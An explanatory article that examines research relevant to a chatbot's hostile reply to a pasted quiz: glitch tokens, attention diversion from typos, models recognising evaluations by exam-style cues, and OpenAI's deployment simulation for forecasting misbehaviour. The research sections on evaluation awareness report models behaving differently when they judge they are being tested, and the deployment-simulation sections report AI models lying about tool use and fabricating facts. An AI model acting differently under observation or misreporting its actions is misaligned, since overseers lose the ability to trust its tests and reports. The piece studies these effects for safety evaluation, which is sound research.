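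Most models split text into tokens with byte-pair encoding (BPE). To build the token list, a program finds the most common pair of neighbouring pieces in a large body of text, merges them into a new piece, and repeats this thousands of times. The tokenizer applies the same merges to prompts in the same order. Before merging, it usually splits the text at spaces and attaches each space to the word after it.

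Here is an invented list of merges, in order:

```
1. i + n     -> in
2. in + c    -> inc
3. m + a     -> ma
4. ma + in   -> main
5. a + u     -> au
6. s + e     -> se
7. au + se   -> ause
8. c + ause  -> cause
9. space + cause -> " cause"
```

With these merges, "main cause" becomes two tokens, "main" and " cause". Without the space, the second merge attaches the "c" to "in", so neither "main" nor "cause" can form, and the tokens are "ma", "inc" and "ause".

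"TrueFalse" probably causes less trouble, because "e" followed by a capital "F" is rare and a tokenizer would normally split between them. But the second token still changes, since token lists often have separate entries for a word with and without a space before it. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) gives " It" as number 632 in GPT-2's list and "It" as number 1026.

| Text | Likely tokens |
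|---|---|
| True False | "True", " False" |
| TrueFalse | "True", "False" |
| True, two spaces, False | "True", " ", " False" |

Each row gives the model a different sequence of vectors. The difference may not matter much, because "False" often appears in program code without a space before it.

A single space can change a model's answer. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model correctly linked "fort awesome" to a library of icons. Without the space, "fortawesome" was a single token, and the model described a game about building forts.

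### The anomalous tokens of 2023

In January 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins were studying how GPT-2 models represent their 50,257 tokens, which GPT-3 also used. They kept finding odd strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp". When they asked a GPT-3 model to repeat these strings, it often gave an unrelated word or an evasion such as "You are not authorized to access this information." One string of question marks and hyphens led it to call Watkins "a fucking idiot", according to *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, a later post about where the strings came from.

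Strange-looking text was not enough to cause this. Rumbelow and Watkins also gave three models examples of strings being repeated, followed by a new string to repeat. The table shows how many strings the models repeated correctly.

| Model | Anomalous tokens | Ordinary words | Random letters and digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 of 85 | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT2-xl | 43 of 85 | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
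| GPT-J | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

A tokenizer cuts a random string into short pieces that the model has seen many times, but " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a single token. It was the username of someone who posted in a Reddit forum where members count upwards, one post at a time. The name was common in the text used to build the token list, so BPE added it, but it was apparently rare in the text used to train the models.

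This matters because training adjusts a token's vector mainly when the token occurs. In simplified form, each training step changes the vector *e*ᵢ of token *i* like this:

*e*ᵢ ← *e*ᵢ − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*e*ᵢ

*L* is the model's error on the current batch of text, and *η* is the size of the step. If token *i* does not occur in the batch, changing its vector would not change the error, so the derivative is zero and the vector stays the same. A token that almost never occurs therefore keeps a nearly random vector. (GPT-2 also uses these vectors to score possible next tokens, so the vectors of its rare tokens do move, but only because the model learns never to predict those tokens.) *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) gives the same basic explanation for what researchers now call glitch tokens, which is that they occur too rarely in training to get a stable vector.

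### Strings from buttons and shop pages

*SolidGoldMagikarp III* uses a list of 140 anomalous tokens. Many came from usernames, game logs and a Japanese mobile game, but some came from website buttons and product pages.

| Token | Probable source |
|---|---|
| "largeDownload" | "View large" and "Download slide", two labels on academic websites that lost the gap between them |
| "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint" | Six button labels in a row: raw, download, clone, embed, report, print |
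| "quickShipAvailable", "isSpecialOrderable", "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" | Data fields in the source code of a shop's page for a dress |
| "soDeliveryDate" | A data field on a broken shop page |

The source of the second string is inferred from its wording. About six of the 140 look like button labels and 15 look like shop fields, counting shorter pieces that have their own tokens, such as "reportprint".

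"largeDownload" is the same kind of debris as "TrueFalse", a fused label that appeared on so many pages that BPE made it a token. When asked to repeat "largeDownload", a GPT-3 model gave answers such as "Blurp" and "Blunt". When asked to repeat "oreAndOnline", a piece of one of the shop fields, the model explained how to pronounce "senal".

These tokens are the clearest known link between interface text and anomalous output. Researchers could put different strings into the same request, see that the model failed on some and repeated others, and explain the failures by how rarely the tokens occurred in training. Nobody has comparable evidence for Gemini's hostile reply.

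The link is narrow, though, because a user had to send one of these exact strings, and shop fields are normally hidden in a page's source code. The fused download label was visible, so a student copying from a journal article could have pasted it. But the published tests mostly involved asking models to repeat or discuss the strings, and nobody seems to have measured what "largeDownload" did when it appeared next to a question. In one related case, ChatGPT apparently treated pasted code from the dress page as possibly containing a malicious script. The string behind the insult to Watkins also has no known source, so the insult is not evidence that button labels cause abusive replies.

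### Token lists since 2023

ChatGPT could repeat the known strings after OpenAI changed it in February 2023. Newer models also have different token lists, built from other text, but these contain rare tokens too. Willison (2023) reported that June that GPT-4 read " davidjl", part of another counting-forum username, as "jndl" or "JDL". Willison (2025) describes a similar problem in DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, which mistook " Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression.

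BPE can also produce rare tokens without any unusual websites. It builds " practitioner" from shorter pieces such as " practition", which stay in the token list even if they hardly ever occur alone. *A new class of glitch tokens*, a forum post from 2024, found only 13 examples of " practition" in a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training text. Most were misspellings, parts of the word "practitioning" or words broken across lines.

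A single stray character can give the model one of these leftover tokens, which it has rarely seen. For example, adding an extra "r" to " practitioner" splits it into " practition" and "err". The post suggests that GPT-4 and GPT-4o are less affected because their larger training sets contain more misspellings and broken lines, which would help them handle similar errors in prompts.

In the broadest recent test, Tang and colleagues asked ten open models, including 2026 versions of Qwen, Gemma and GLM, to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. The models failed at least one task on between 11.9% and 19.5% of tokens, or thousands of tokens per model. Most of these failures are probably ordinary mistakes. Models are often bad at spelling and counting letters because they receive whole tokens, and for between 15% and 29% of the failing tokens, they failed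 only the counting task.

The mistakes carried over into more useful tasks. On a sample of failing tokens, five models copied text containing the token correctly only 39.5% of the time. Tang and colleagues then split the same characters into different tokens, and accuracy rose to 65.7%. Since the text had not changed, the original split must have caused many of the errors.

The replacements also give a rough idea of how far the damage spreads. They changed accuracy on questions about neighbouring normal tokens by at most 0.2 percentage points. If glitch tokens seriously disrupted the words around them, removing them should have helped more. The new tokenization did make the text after a glitch token slightly easier for the model to predict, by 3.8% on average.

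Developers of commercial models rarely allow such complete tests. Tang and colleagues cite user reports of glitches in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but the reports don't include failure rates. "Listen" is a common word, so there is no reason to think it is a glitch token in any of these models.

### Which fragments a model uses

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied prompts that consist almost entirely of fragments. They took unfinished sentences from Wikipedia and recorded how a model continued them. An algorithm then searched for ten tokens that would produce exactly the same continuation, changing one token at a time and keeping the changes that made that continuation more likely.

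The resulting prompts look like very bad copy-paste accidents. One contains "autoimmune", "antibodies" and a jumble of word pieces and symbols, and ends in "they". The model continued it with "attack the body's own tissues."

The main analysis covers 208 such prompts for Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose training data is public. The researchers first deleted tokens as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73% of the prompts and removed about a fifth of all tokens. Digits, punctuation and other non-linguistic pieces made up 47% of the deleted tokens, compared with 24% of those that remained.

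They then replaced each remaining token with 10,000 common alternatives, one at a time. Some tokens were fillers, meaning that the position had to be occupied but hundreds of unrelated tokens worked equally well. Others were keywords with few substitutes, most of them related in meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran".

The last token mattered most. The algorithm could rarely delete or replace it without changing the continuation, and this token usually led naturally into the next word, as "they" does into "attack". Earlier tokens still mattered as a group, because shuffling them ruined the continuation even when the last token stayed in place.

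Rakotonirina and colleagues repeated the tests on the original Wikipedia sentences and found a similar pattern. On average, they could delete 61% of the tokens without changing the continuation, and the last token was again the most important. Nonsense prompts therefore seem to exploit the way models process normal text.

None of these experiments used pasted web pages, so applying their results to debris is an inference. A model may well ignore "(1 point)", since digits and punctuation were often unnecessary in the experiments. A button label could act as a keyword if it fit a likely continuation. Debris at the end of a message probably has more influence than debris at the start.

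The effect at the end of a prompt is probably weaker in a chatbot, where the chat template's markers come between the user's last word and the reply. Only one of the six models in the study had been trained to follow instructions. It was also the only one for which keeping the last token in place made no significant difference when natural prompts were shuffled. The largest model had 12 billion parameters, so the pattern could differ in current chatbots. The effect also fits the Gemini case poorly, because the "TrueFalse" that ended the last message had caused no trouble earlier in the conversation.

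### Does damaged text divert attention?

After the tokens become vectors, a model uses attention to combine information from different positions. For each position *i*, it calculates a score *s*ᵢⱼ for every position *j* that it can use, then turns the scores into weights:

*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ)

Attention weights add up to 1, so if a stray fragment gets a weight of 0.3, only 0.7 remains for everything else, including the question. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier work in which glitch tokens changed attention patterns considerably. Ordinary typing errors might have a similar but smaller effect.

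Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested this on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks covering reading, common sense and school maths. In most tests they altered a tenth of the words, either by replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard or by swapping two adjacent letters. For comparison, they also added fillers such as "um" and "you know".

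The letter errors lowered the models' average accuracy by 11 to 17 points, while the fillers changed it by less than one. Keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9.3 points with reasoning turned off and by 14.7 with reasoning set to high. More reasoning did not solve the problem, although the gap between the two settings could partly be chance because each benchmark had only 100 questions.

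Zhu and colleagues measured the share of attention that went to the damaged words. When swaps altered a tenth of the words, that share was 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and 31% in Qwen3.5 9B. With fillers, it stayed below 2.5%. They call the effect "attention diversion" and argue that it begins when a misspelled word breaks into unusual tokens.

Another test was meant to separate the effect of broken words from that of the extra length they add to a prompt. On 500 maths questions, Llama scored 66.2% with harmless padding and 64.2% with keyboard errors that added the same number of tokens, a difference of only ten questions. With swapped letters it scored 68.2%, higher than with padding. These results only weakly support the claim that broken words, rather than length, caused the loss. The near-zero effect of fillers in the main results is better evidence.

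### Cause or correlate?

A model could give more attention to damaged words without this being the reason for its mistakes. To find out, Zhu and colleagues intervened in the calculation itself. They ran maths questions with swapped letters and restored the attention weights from the clean version, the token vectors from the clean version, or both. They measured recovery as:

recovery = (accuracy after restoring − damaged accuracy) / (clean accuracy − damaged accuracy)

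| Restored | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Token vectors only | +56% | +25% | −27% | +21% |
| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% | −50% |

The errors had lowered Llama's score by 34 points. Restoring the attention alone lowered it by about another 14, while restoring both attention and content raised it by about 24. If misdirected attention alone were the main cause, restoring it should have helped. Zhu and colleagues conclude that attention and content depend on each other, because attention aimed at the right place is little use if the wrong word is there.

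The test used only 100 questions per model, and many of the intervals are wide. Restoring both parts should nearly recreate the clean calculation, but it recovered at most 71% of the loss. The procedure itself probably does some damage, which would make the results for attention alone look worse than they should.

Attention seems to play a part in how a model processes damaged text, but other results suggest that the amount diverted to the damage is mainly a correlate of wrong answers rather than a cause. In a separate analysis of 237 maths answers, this amount did not predict which answers became wrong once the researchers accounted for whether an error had damaged a number. Answers became wrong 77% of the time when a number was damaged and 33% of the time otherwise.

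Some of the number errors have a simpler explanation. Swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, which changes the question and its correct answer, so the swap is not a perturbation by the usual definition. A model that solves the new problem correctly has not misread anything.

The most relevant experiment for copy-paste debris used maths problems that contained an irrelevant sentence. Zhu and colleagues swapped letters either in the part needed for the answer or in the irrelevant sentence. Swaps in the needed part lowered accuracy by 21 points, while those in the irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5 points, which was not clearly different from zero, even though they also diverted attention.

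This suggests that a garbled button label should usually matter less than a fused word in the question, and that a damaged number should matter most. Copying 10² from a page often produces "102", and the model may have no way to recover the original.

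## When a pasted quiz makes a real request look like a test

Debris can also make a real request look like a test. Point values, question numbers and answer options are signs of an exam, and developers routinely test language models with exams. A student who pastes "Question 16 (1 point)" with "TrueFalse" below it sends a prompt that looks a lot like an item from MMLU.

A model shows evaluation awareness when it classifies its situation as a test, correctly or not. Researchers mostly worry that models will behave better in tests than in real use. A pasted quiz could instead lead a model to treat a real request as a test. This could explain a hostile reply only if exam-like text leads a model to classify the request as a test, that classification changes its behaviour, and the change can include abuse. The evidence is good for the first condition and mixed for the second, and there is none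 for the third.

### How often real conversations look like tests

For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts, each in a fresh conversation, and asked whether they came from real use or an evaluation. Some were real ChatGPT conversations, and others came from tests, including competition maths, programming and scenarios designed to reveal scheming. The model labelled 5.38% of the real conversations as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of tests.

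The detector's written reasoning relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Its false alarms mostly involved users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with school assignments.

The 5.38% figure covers all kinds of conversation, so the rate for pasted quizzes could be much higher. The researchers call the pattern in the false alarms anecdotal and did not count how many were school assignments. They also asked the detector a direct question, which is different from a model thinking of a test unprompted. When they searched GPT-5.2's reasoning, they found explicit thoughts about being in an alignment test in only 0.018% of real conversations, and more general reasoning about the oversight process, which they call "metagaming", in 0.12%.

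The 0.018% is less reassuring for homework because it counts thoughts about alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The same search found no such thoughts in tests of maths and coding ability, which are much closer to a quiz.

A model can also recognise a test question without concluding that it is being tested itself. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) counted how often Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, remarked in its reasoning that it was looking at a test question, and how often it mentioned an intention to evaluate it. On MMLU, it made the first remark in 34.5% of cases and never made the second. The first remark would be correct for a pasted quiz, which is a test of the student.

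They then trained the model to put the sign "§" in its reply whenever it classified a prompt as an evaluation. The trained model marked 99.7% of MMLU questions, 14.8% of real WildChat prompts and 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test. An exam-like question seems to have been a much stronger cue than a suspicious request. Part of this difference may come from the training, which used benchmark examples with the sign and WildChat examples without it. The model also marked only 18.9% of the items in a multiple-choice safety test, so answer options alone were not enough.

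A system prompt stating that the conversation was not an evaluation could override these cues, lowering the rate on MMLU from 99.7% to 0.1%. Stating that the model was in deployment lowered it only to 98.3%, possibly because a developer can also test a model that is already in use. A student who pastes a quiz without comment gives the model neither piece of information.

Not every such cue makes a test unrealistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes cues in the task from cues in the test environment. If people bring the same tasks to a model in real use, cues in the task will probably trigger thoughts of a test there too, so the test remains a reasonable guide to behaviour. By this argument, exam-style benchmarks are more realistic for homework than for most other chatbot uses.

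### What a probe can show

Asking a model whether it is in a test may put the idea into its reasoning. Researchers can avoid this with a probe, a small classifier that they train on a model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing a prompt. If **h** is the list of activations at one layer, a typical probe computes:

P(test) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w** · **h** + *b*)))

Training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b* so that the probability is close to 1 for test prompts and close to 0 for the others. In an invented example with only two activations, 2 and −1, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and *b* = −1. The sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of about 82%.

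A successful probe shows that the activations contain information separating the two groups, but not what that information is about or whether the model uses it. Most earlier probes were trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, which differ in layout as well as purpose.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two. She trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish questions in MMLU and two similar benchmarks from opening messages in ShareGPT, matched for length. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote some of the real messages in benchmark form, for example as multiple-choice questions with four options. The table shows how often a probe classed each group as a test.

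| Prompts | Purpose | Layout | Probe trained on benchmarks and chat | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue test | Test | Conversation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real messages | Real use | Conversation | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real messages in benchmark form | Real use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The last row, where real requests are laid out like an exam, is the closest to a pasted quiz. The ordinary probe misclassified these requests 94.5% of the time. Rewriting the messages in a formal, academic tone without an exam layout had almost no effect, so the cue was the layout rather than the tone.

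The fall to 7.2% shows that the probe need not rely on layout. When the training data contained both layouts for both purposes, it learned to use something else, but it is less clear that this was a representation of being tested. The prompts used to check the probe came from the same four sources as its training data, so it could have learned to recognise the sources, including any habits of DeepSeek-V3's writing. The opening line of a dialogue is also a weak example of a test, and Devbunova treats it as an approximation. Her results cover only one small model and this simple type of probe.

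Models' own judgments have the same weakness. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked open models to tell tests from real use. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. On ordinary chat transcripts, the best of 37 models scored 0.714. On Devbunova's four groups, the best of 32 scored only 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which had done fairly well on the transcripts, scored close to 0.5.

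### Larger models use other cues too

Current chatbots are much larger than Llama 3.1 8B and may rely on different evidence. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six open models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain their choices. A larger model then sorted the explanations by type.

In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons were about the format or artificial-looking details such as made-up names. Near 12 billion parameters, this fell to about 60%, and roughly 35% of the reasons involved recognising a particular benchmark or working out what the prompt was for.

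Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each token contributed to the classification in two models from the same family. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total contribution in the smaller model, Phi-3 Mini, and about 45% in Phi-3 Medium. A few bits of quiz layout could therefore have a large effect on a small model, while a larger one uses more of the prompt.

Format was still the most common reason in the larger models, though, which had 12 to 14 billion parameters. The trend may not continue steadily beyond that size. GPT-5.2 is far more capable, and its reasoning as OpenAI's detector still relied largely on format. In both results, a model's stated reasons may also differ from what determined its answer.

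### What changes when a task sounds like an exam

If a model mistakes a student's pasted quiz for a test of the model, this matters to the student only if it changes the reply. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) compared two wordings of the same tasks on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. One wording read like an exam with a marking rubric and asked for careful, step-by-step work, while the other was casual and asked only for the answer.

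The table shows the effect of the exam-like wording on arithmetic and calendar problems, at two settings for how much the model reasons.

| Measure | Medium reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Length of reasoning | +363 characters | +296 characters |
| Accuracy | +2 points | +12 points |
| Replies that gave only the answer | −42 points | −40 points |

The model almost never refused under either wording. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that exam-like wording mostly changes presentation, and treat the longer reasoning and extra text as signs of evaluation awareness.

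The experiment can't support that second claim, because the wordings also gave different instructions. A model that shows its steps when asked to, and leaves them out when asked for only the answer, is doing what the user wants. The accuracy gain could also easily be chance, since each comparison has 50 runs on each side and 12 points is a difference of six correct answers.

A second task, repairing short programs, has the same problem. At high reasoning, the exam-like wording made the model put its repair in the required format for five more of the 19 programs, a rise of 26 percentage points, but did not increase the share of repairs that contained the expected correction. If the layout of a pasted quiz has a similar effect, a student might get an answer that is better formatted but no more likely to be right.

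### What changes when a model expects to be graded

The evidence of an effect on safety behaviour is stronger, but it is hard to interpret. Nayan and colleagues added short statements to harmful requests and measured how often 35 open models complied. On average, the models complied 18.0% of the time without a statement and 13.2% of the time with a statement that a grader would assess the response. It looks as if the models were more careful because their responses would be assessed.

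But telling the models that the situation was real reduced compliance even further, to 12.2%. Two nearly opposite statements had almost the same effect, so a belief about being tested cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps both made the request seem more serious. The models that were best at recognising tests were the least affected by such statements, though one would expect them to be the most affected if recognition caused the change.

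The effect also seems to be smaller for harmless requests, which include most homework. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) describes an experiment with four models and six languages, in which some prompts began with a note announcing a scored safety evaluation and others with a note about ordinary use. The difference between the notes changed behaviour about three and a half times as much on harmful requests as on harmless ones. A point value is a far weaker hint than an open announcement, so its effect on a harmless quiz is presumably even smaller.

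Researchers can avoid the problem of wording by changing the model directly, pushing its activations towards or away from the pattern associated with tests. Several groups have found that the model refuses more when they push towards that pattern. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) show why this is weaker evidence than it seems in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*.

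They worked with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and looked for neurons (single activations inside a layer) whose activity changed when the model wrote that it was being tested. They fixed up to 30,000 of these neurons at their usual values and gave the model harmful requests. Even on requests where the model had never mentioned a test, the refusal rate fell from 56.5% to 46.4%. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons lowered it only to 54.5%.

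The same neurons apparently contribute to refusal directly. Across all the requests in this test, the loss of written remarks about being tested explained only 4–10% of the fall in refusals, and even that could be due to chance. About half came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusal. Unspoken awareness of being tested could explain at most the remaining 39–47%. An experimenter who reduces "test awareness" in this model therefore also reduces refusal, and could easily mistake the first change for the cause of the second.

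Other results are mixed. In their review of earlier work, Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which removing or adding thoughts about tests changed how often models took covert actions. They also cite work by Knecht and colleagues, who found at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. Recognising a test probably changes how some models behave in some situations, most clearly when the request is harmful. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for a student's quiz.

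### Answering by sentence pattern

A quiz layout could affect a model's reply even if the model doesn't classify the prompt as a test. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, a study led from MIT and Northeastern University, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found that models can associate a sentence pattern with a subject and answer based on the pattern. In their best-known example, a model answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech as "Where is Paris located?"

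In a controlled test, researchers trained OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia and gave each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, its own sentence pattern. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the facts correctly in the training wording and 93% when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites. Accuracy fell to 40% when they put the same facts into a pattern from another subject.

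The nonsense example is less typical than its fame suggests, because the same model was correct only 13% of the time when random words filled the right pattern. Zewe, writing for MIT News, reports that models often gave the correct answer even when the question was complete nonsense. In this experiment, that description fits the questions that used opposites much better than those that used random words.

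Shaib and colleagues found similar drops in commercial models, but their method makes these harder to trust. In judging whether a text was positive or negative, GPT-4o scored 69% with familiar patterns and 36% with unfamiliar ones, after the researchers had replaced some words with synonyms. They did not know which patterns GPT-4o had seen in training, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it. The unfamiliar patterns were therefore ones it had just failed on, and a gap would be likely even if those failures had nothing to do with grammar. The researchers call the GPT-4o results speculative because they could not confirm its training data. They did not test reasoning models.

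The pattern of the surrounding text also affected refusals, even though that text didn't mention a test. OLMo-2 7B refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests, but only 2.5% when the researchers put a phrase from a set of reasoning exercises before each one. A phrase from a set of maths problems, placed after each request, raised refusals to 65.2%. The reasoning phrase was itself an instruction to invent a question and explain it, so it changed the task as well as the grammar.

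True-or-false questions are among the most rigid patterns a student can paste, and models have presumably seen a great many followed by "True" or "False". A model that answers by matching patterns should therefore be more likely to give an ordinary quiz answer, though it might be wrong. Pattern-matching thus makes a personal attack harder to explain.

### From exam to abuse

The researchers reported no insults in these experiments. They found changes in the length, format and accuracy of replies, and in how often a model refused or complied with harmful requests. They did not count insults, so, as with the accuracy tests, they could have missed a rare one.

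The Gemini conversation doesn't fit the known effects well. The last message looked more like an exam than the earlier quiz items did, but if Gemini had taken it for a test, it would probably have given a longer answer or perhaps refused, judging by findings from other models.

The earlier idea that Gemini was continuing a story about a machine that snaps could fill this gap. Stories in which people test an AI and it turns on them are fairly common, and an exam might have made Gemini more likely to continue one. This is speculation, and it attributes Gemini's response mostly to the story rather than to the exam.

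The forum post's explanation, that Gemini was reacting to cheating, requires fewer assumptions because Gemini would only have had to recognise the quiz as a student's exam. Qwen's remarks on MMLU show that a model can recognise test questions without thinking that someone is testing it. But a model that objected to cheating would normally decline or tell the student to do the work himself, and Gemini had already given this student the answers to six quiz questions.

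## Replaying real conversations before a model is released

Researchers wrote or altered most of the prompts in the experiments described so far. A developer can instead take messages that people sent to an older model and have a new model answer them before its release. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation and published a study of it in June 2026. The replayed messages include any debris that users pasted.

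### Why test prompts are tidier than real ones

According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, ordinary tests tend to cover too few kinds of use, concentrate on prompts that are likely to cause trouble, and look like tests to the model. Narrow coverage is probably the biggest of these problems when testing the effects of copy-paste debris, because test writers such as red-teamers are unlikely to think of including it.

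Language models now write many test prompts by playing a user, and several studies have compared these simulated users with real people. In the customer-service tasks of *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), only 1% of the messages GPT-4o wrote as a customer were short, compared with 29% of those from real people. Simulated customers also tended to give all the relevant details at once and stay patient when the AI agent made mistakes. This made the tasks easier for the agent, which succeeded up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers but 63.6% with real people. A developer who tested only with simulated customers would therefore have overestimated the agent's success rate.

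Simulated users still differ from real ones when the model is told to write shorter messages. In *AutoSim* (2026), a simulated user of a search tool averaged 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. After telling the model to be terse and showing it real messages, a classifier could still separate simulated from real sessions with an AUROC of at least 0.85, where guessing gives 0.5. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users are too polite, and *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found that 24 simulators fell well short of the range of real behaviour in coding and writing tasks.

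These results concern length, tone and content, so they are only indirect evidence about debris. But a model simulating a student has no web page to copy from, so it will presumably write the question cleanly unless instructed to add debris.

Anthropic has tried to make artificial conversations more realistic in Petri, its tool for having one model test another. A classifier now checks each turn for behaviour that a real user would be unlikely to show. This should catch text that looks artificial, but it would probably miss the absence of copy-paste debris, because a quiz question looks natural without a stray button label.

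Some tests already use real messages, such as OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of conversations in which earlier models gave poor replies, so they may well contain debris. In the system card for GPT-5.4 (the safety report published with the model), OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic. Because the prompts were selected for poor replies, they are useful for measuring progress on known problems but a poor guide to how often those problems occur.

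### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose a student sent the tides message to ChatGPT in January, and OpenAI plans to release a new model in March. Deployment simulation has five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. If they pick the tides message, they keep its conversation prefix, which is everything up to and including that message, and drop the old model's reply and anything after it.
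2. The new model answers the message under conditions as close as possible to those in the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to the list and settle the instructions for the language model that grades the replies. The share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast.
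5. After the release, the same grader examines real replies from the new model, and the researchers compare the real rates with the forecast.

The new model writes only one reply to each prefix. In a longer conversation, the prefix contains the old model's earlier replies, so the new model continues a conversation it did not take part in. In early experiments, the researchers also simulated further turns but found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

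They measure the error of a forecast as a factor:

error = max(forecast / real rate, real rate / forecast)

If the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000 replies, the error is 1.5 whether the real rate turns out to be 15 or 6.67.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as lying about using a tool.

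The researchers first checked whether the method could predict if a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Only 13 comparable cases involved a change of at least 1.5-fold. The method was right in 12 of them (92%), and the Challenging Prompts were right in 7 (54%). With smaller changes included, the scores were closer, at 20 and 16 out of 27. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six errors among the 13 cases concerned extremism, where the models' failure rates on the prompts were all zero and so could not be used to predict a direction.

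Predicted and real rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts for three models. This doesn't show that the forecasts were close to the real rates. A method can get a high correlation just by distinguishing common misbehaviours from rare ones, and the correlation would be 1 even if every forecast were half the real rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also reports a median error of 1.5-fold, which is easier to interpret.

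Assuming that nothing will change is a forecast that takes much less work. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The simulation did better for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI considers the large changes the most important to predict, which is reasonable. But a developer doesn't know before the release which rates will change that much, so it can't use the simulation only where it works best.

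The table shows three of the better forecasts for GPT-5.4 and three of the worse ones, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
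| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The best arguments for and against the method come from its forecasts for two behaviours. Lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. What the researchers call calculator hacking, where a model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, also became three times as common, but the simulation had predicted that it would nearly disappear. That forecast was about 21 times too low.

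To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 reanswer messages from its own real conversations. A perfect replay would have produced the same rates as the original replies. The rates differed for calculator hacking and most of the other large errors, so the main fault was in the replay rather than in the use of older messages. The researchers suspect that their software for generating replies differed from ChatGPT's, a problem they say they have since fixed. With a perfect replay, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold.

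The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the only ones in the study that the team made without seeing the outcomes. The team registered one set before the model's release, improved the method, and registered another set after the release, before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. They later corrected two mistakes in the figures used for comparison, and both corrections made the simulation look worse. The simulation still had a slightly better average score than the Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not treat that result as confirmed because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

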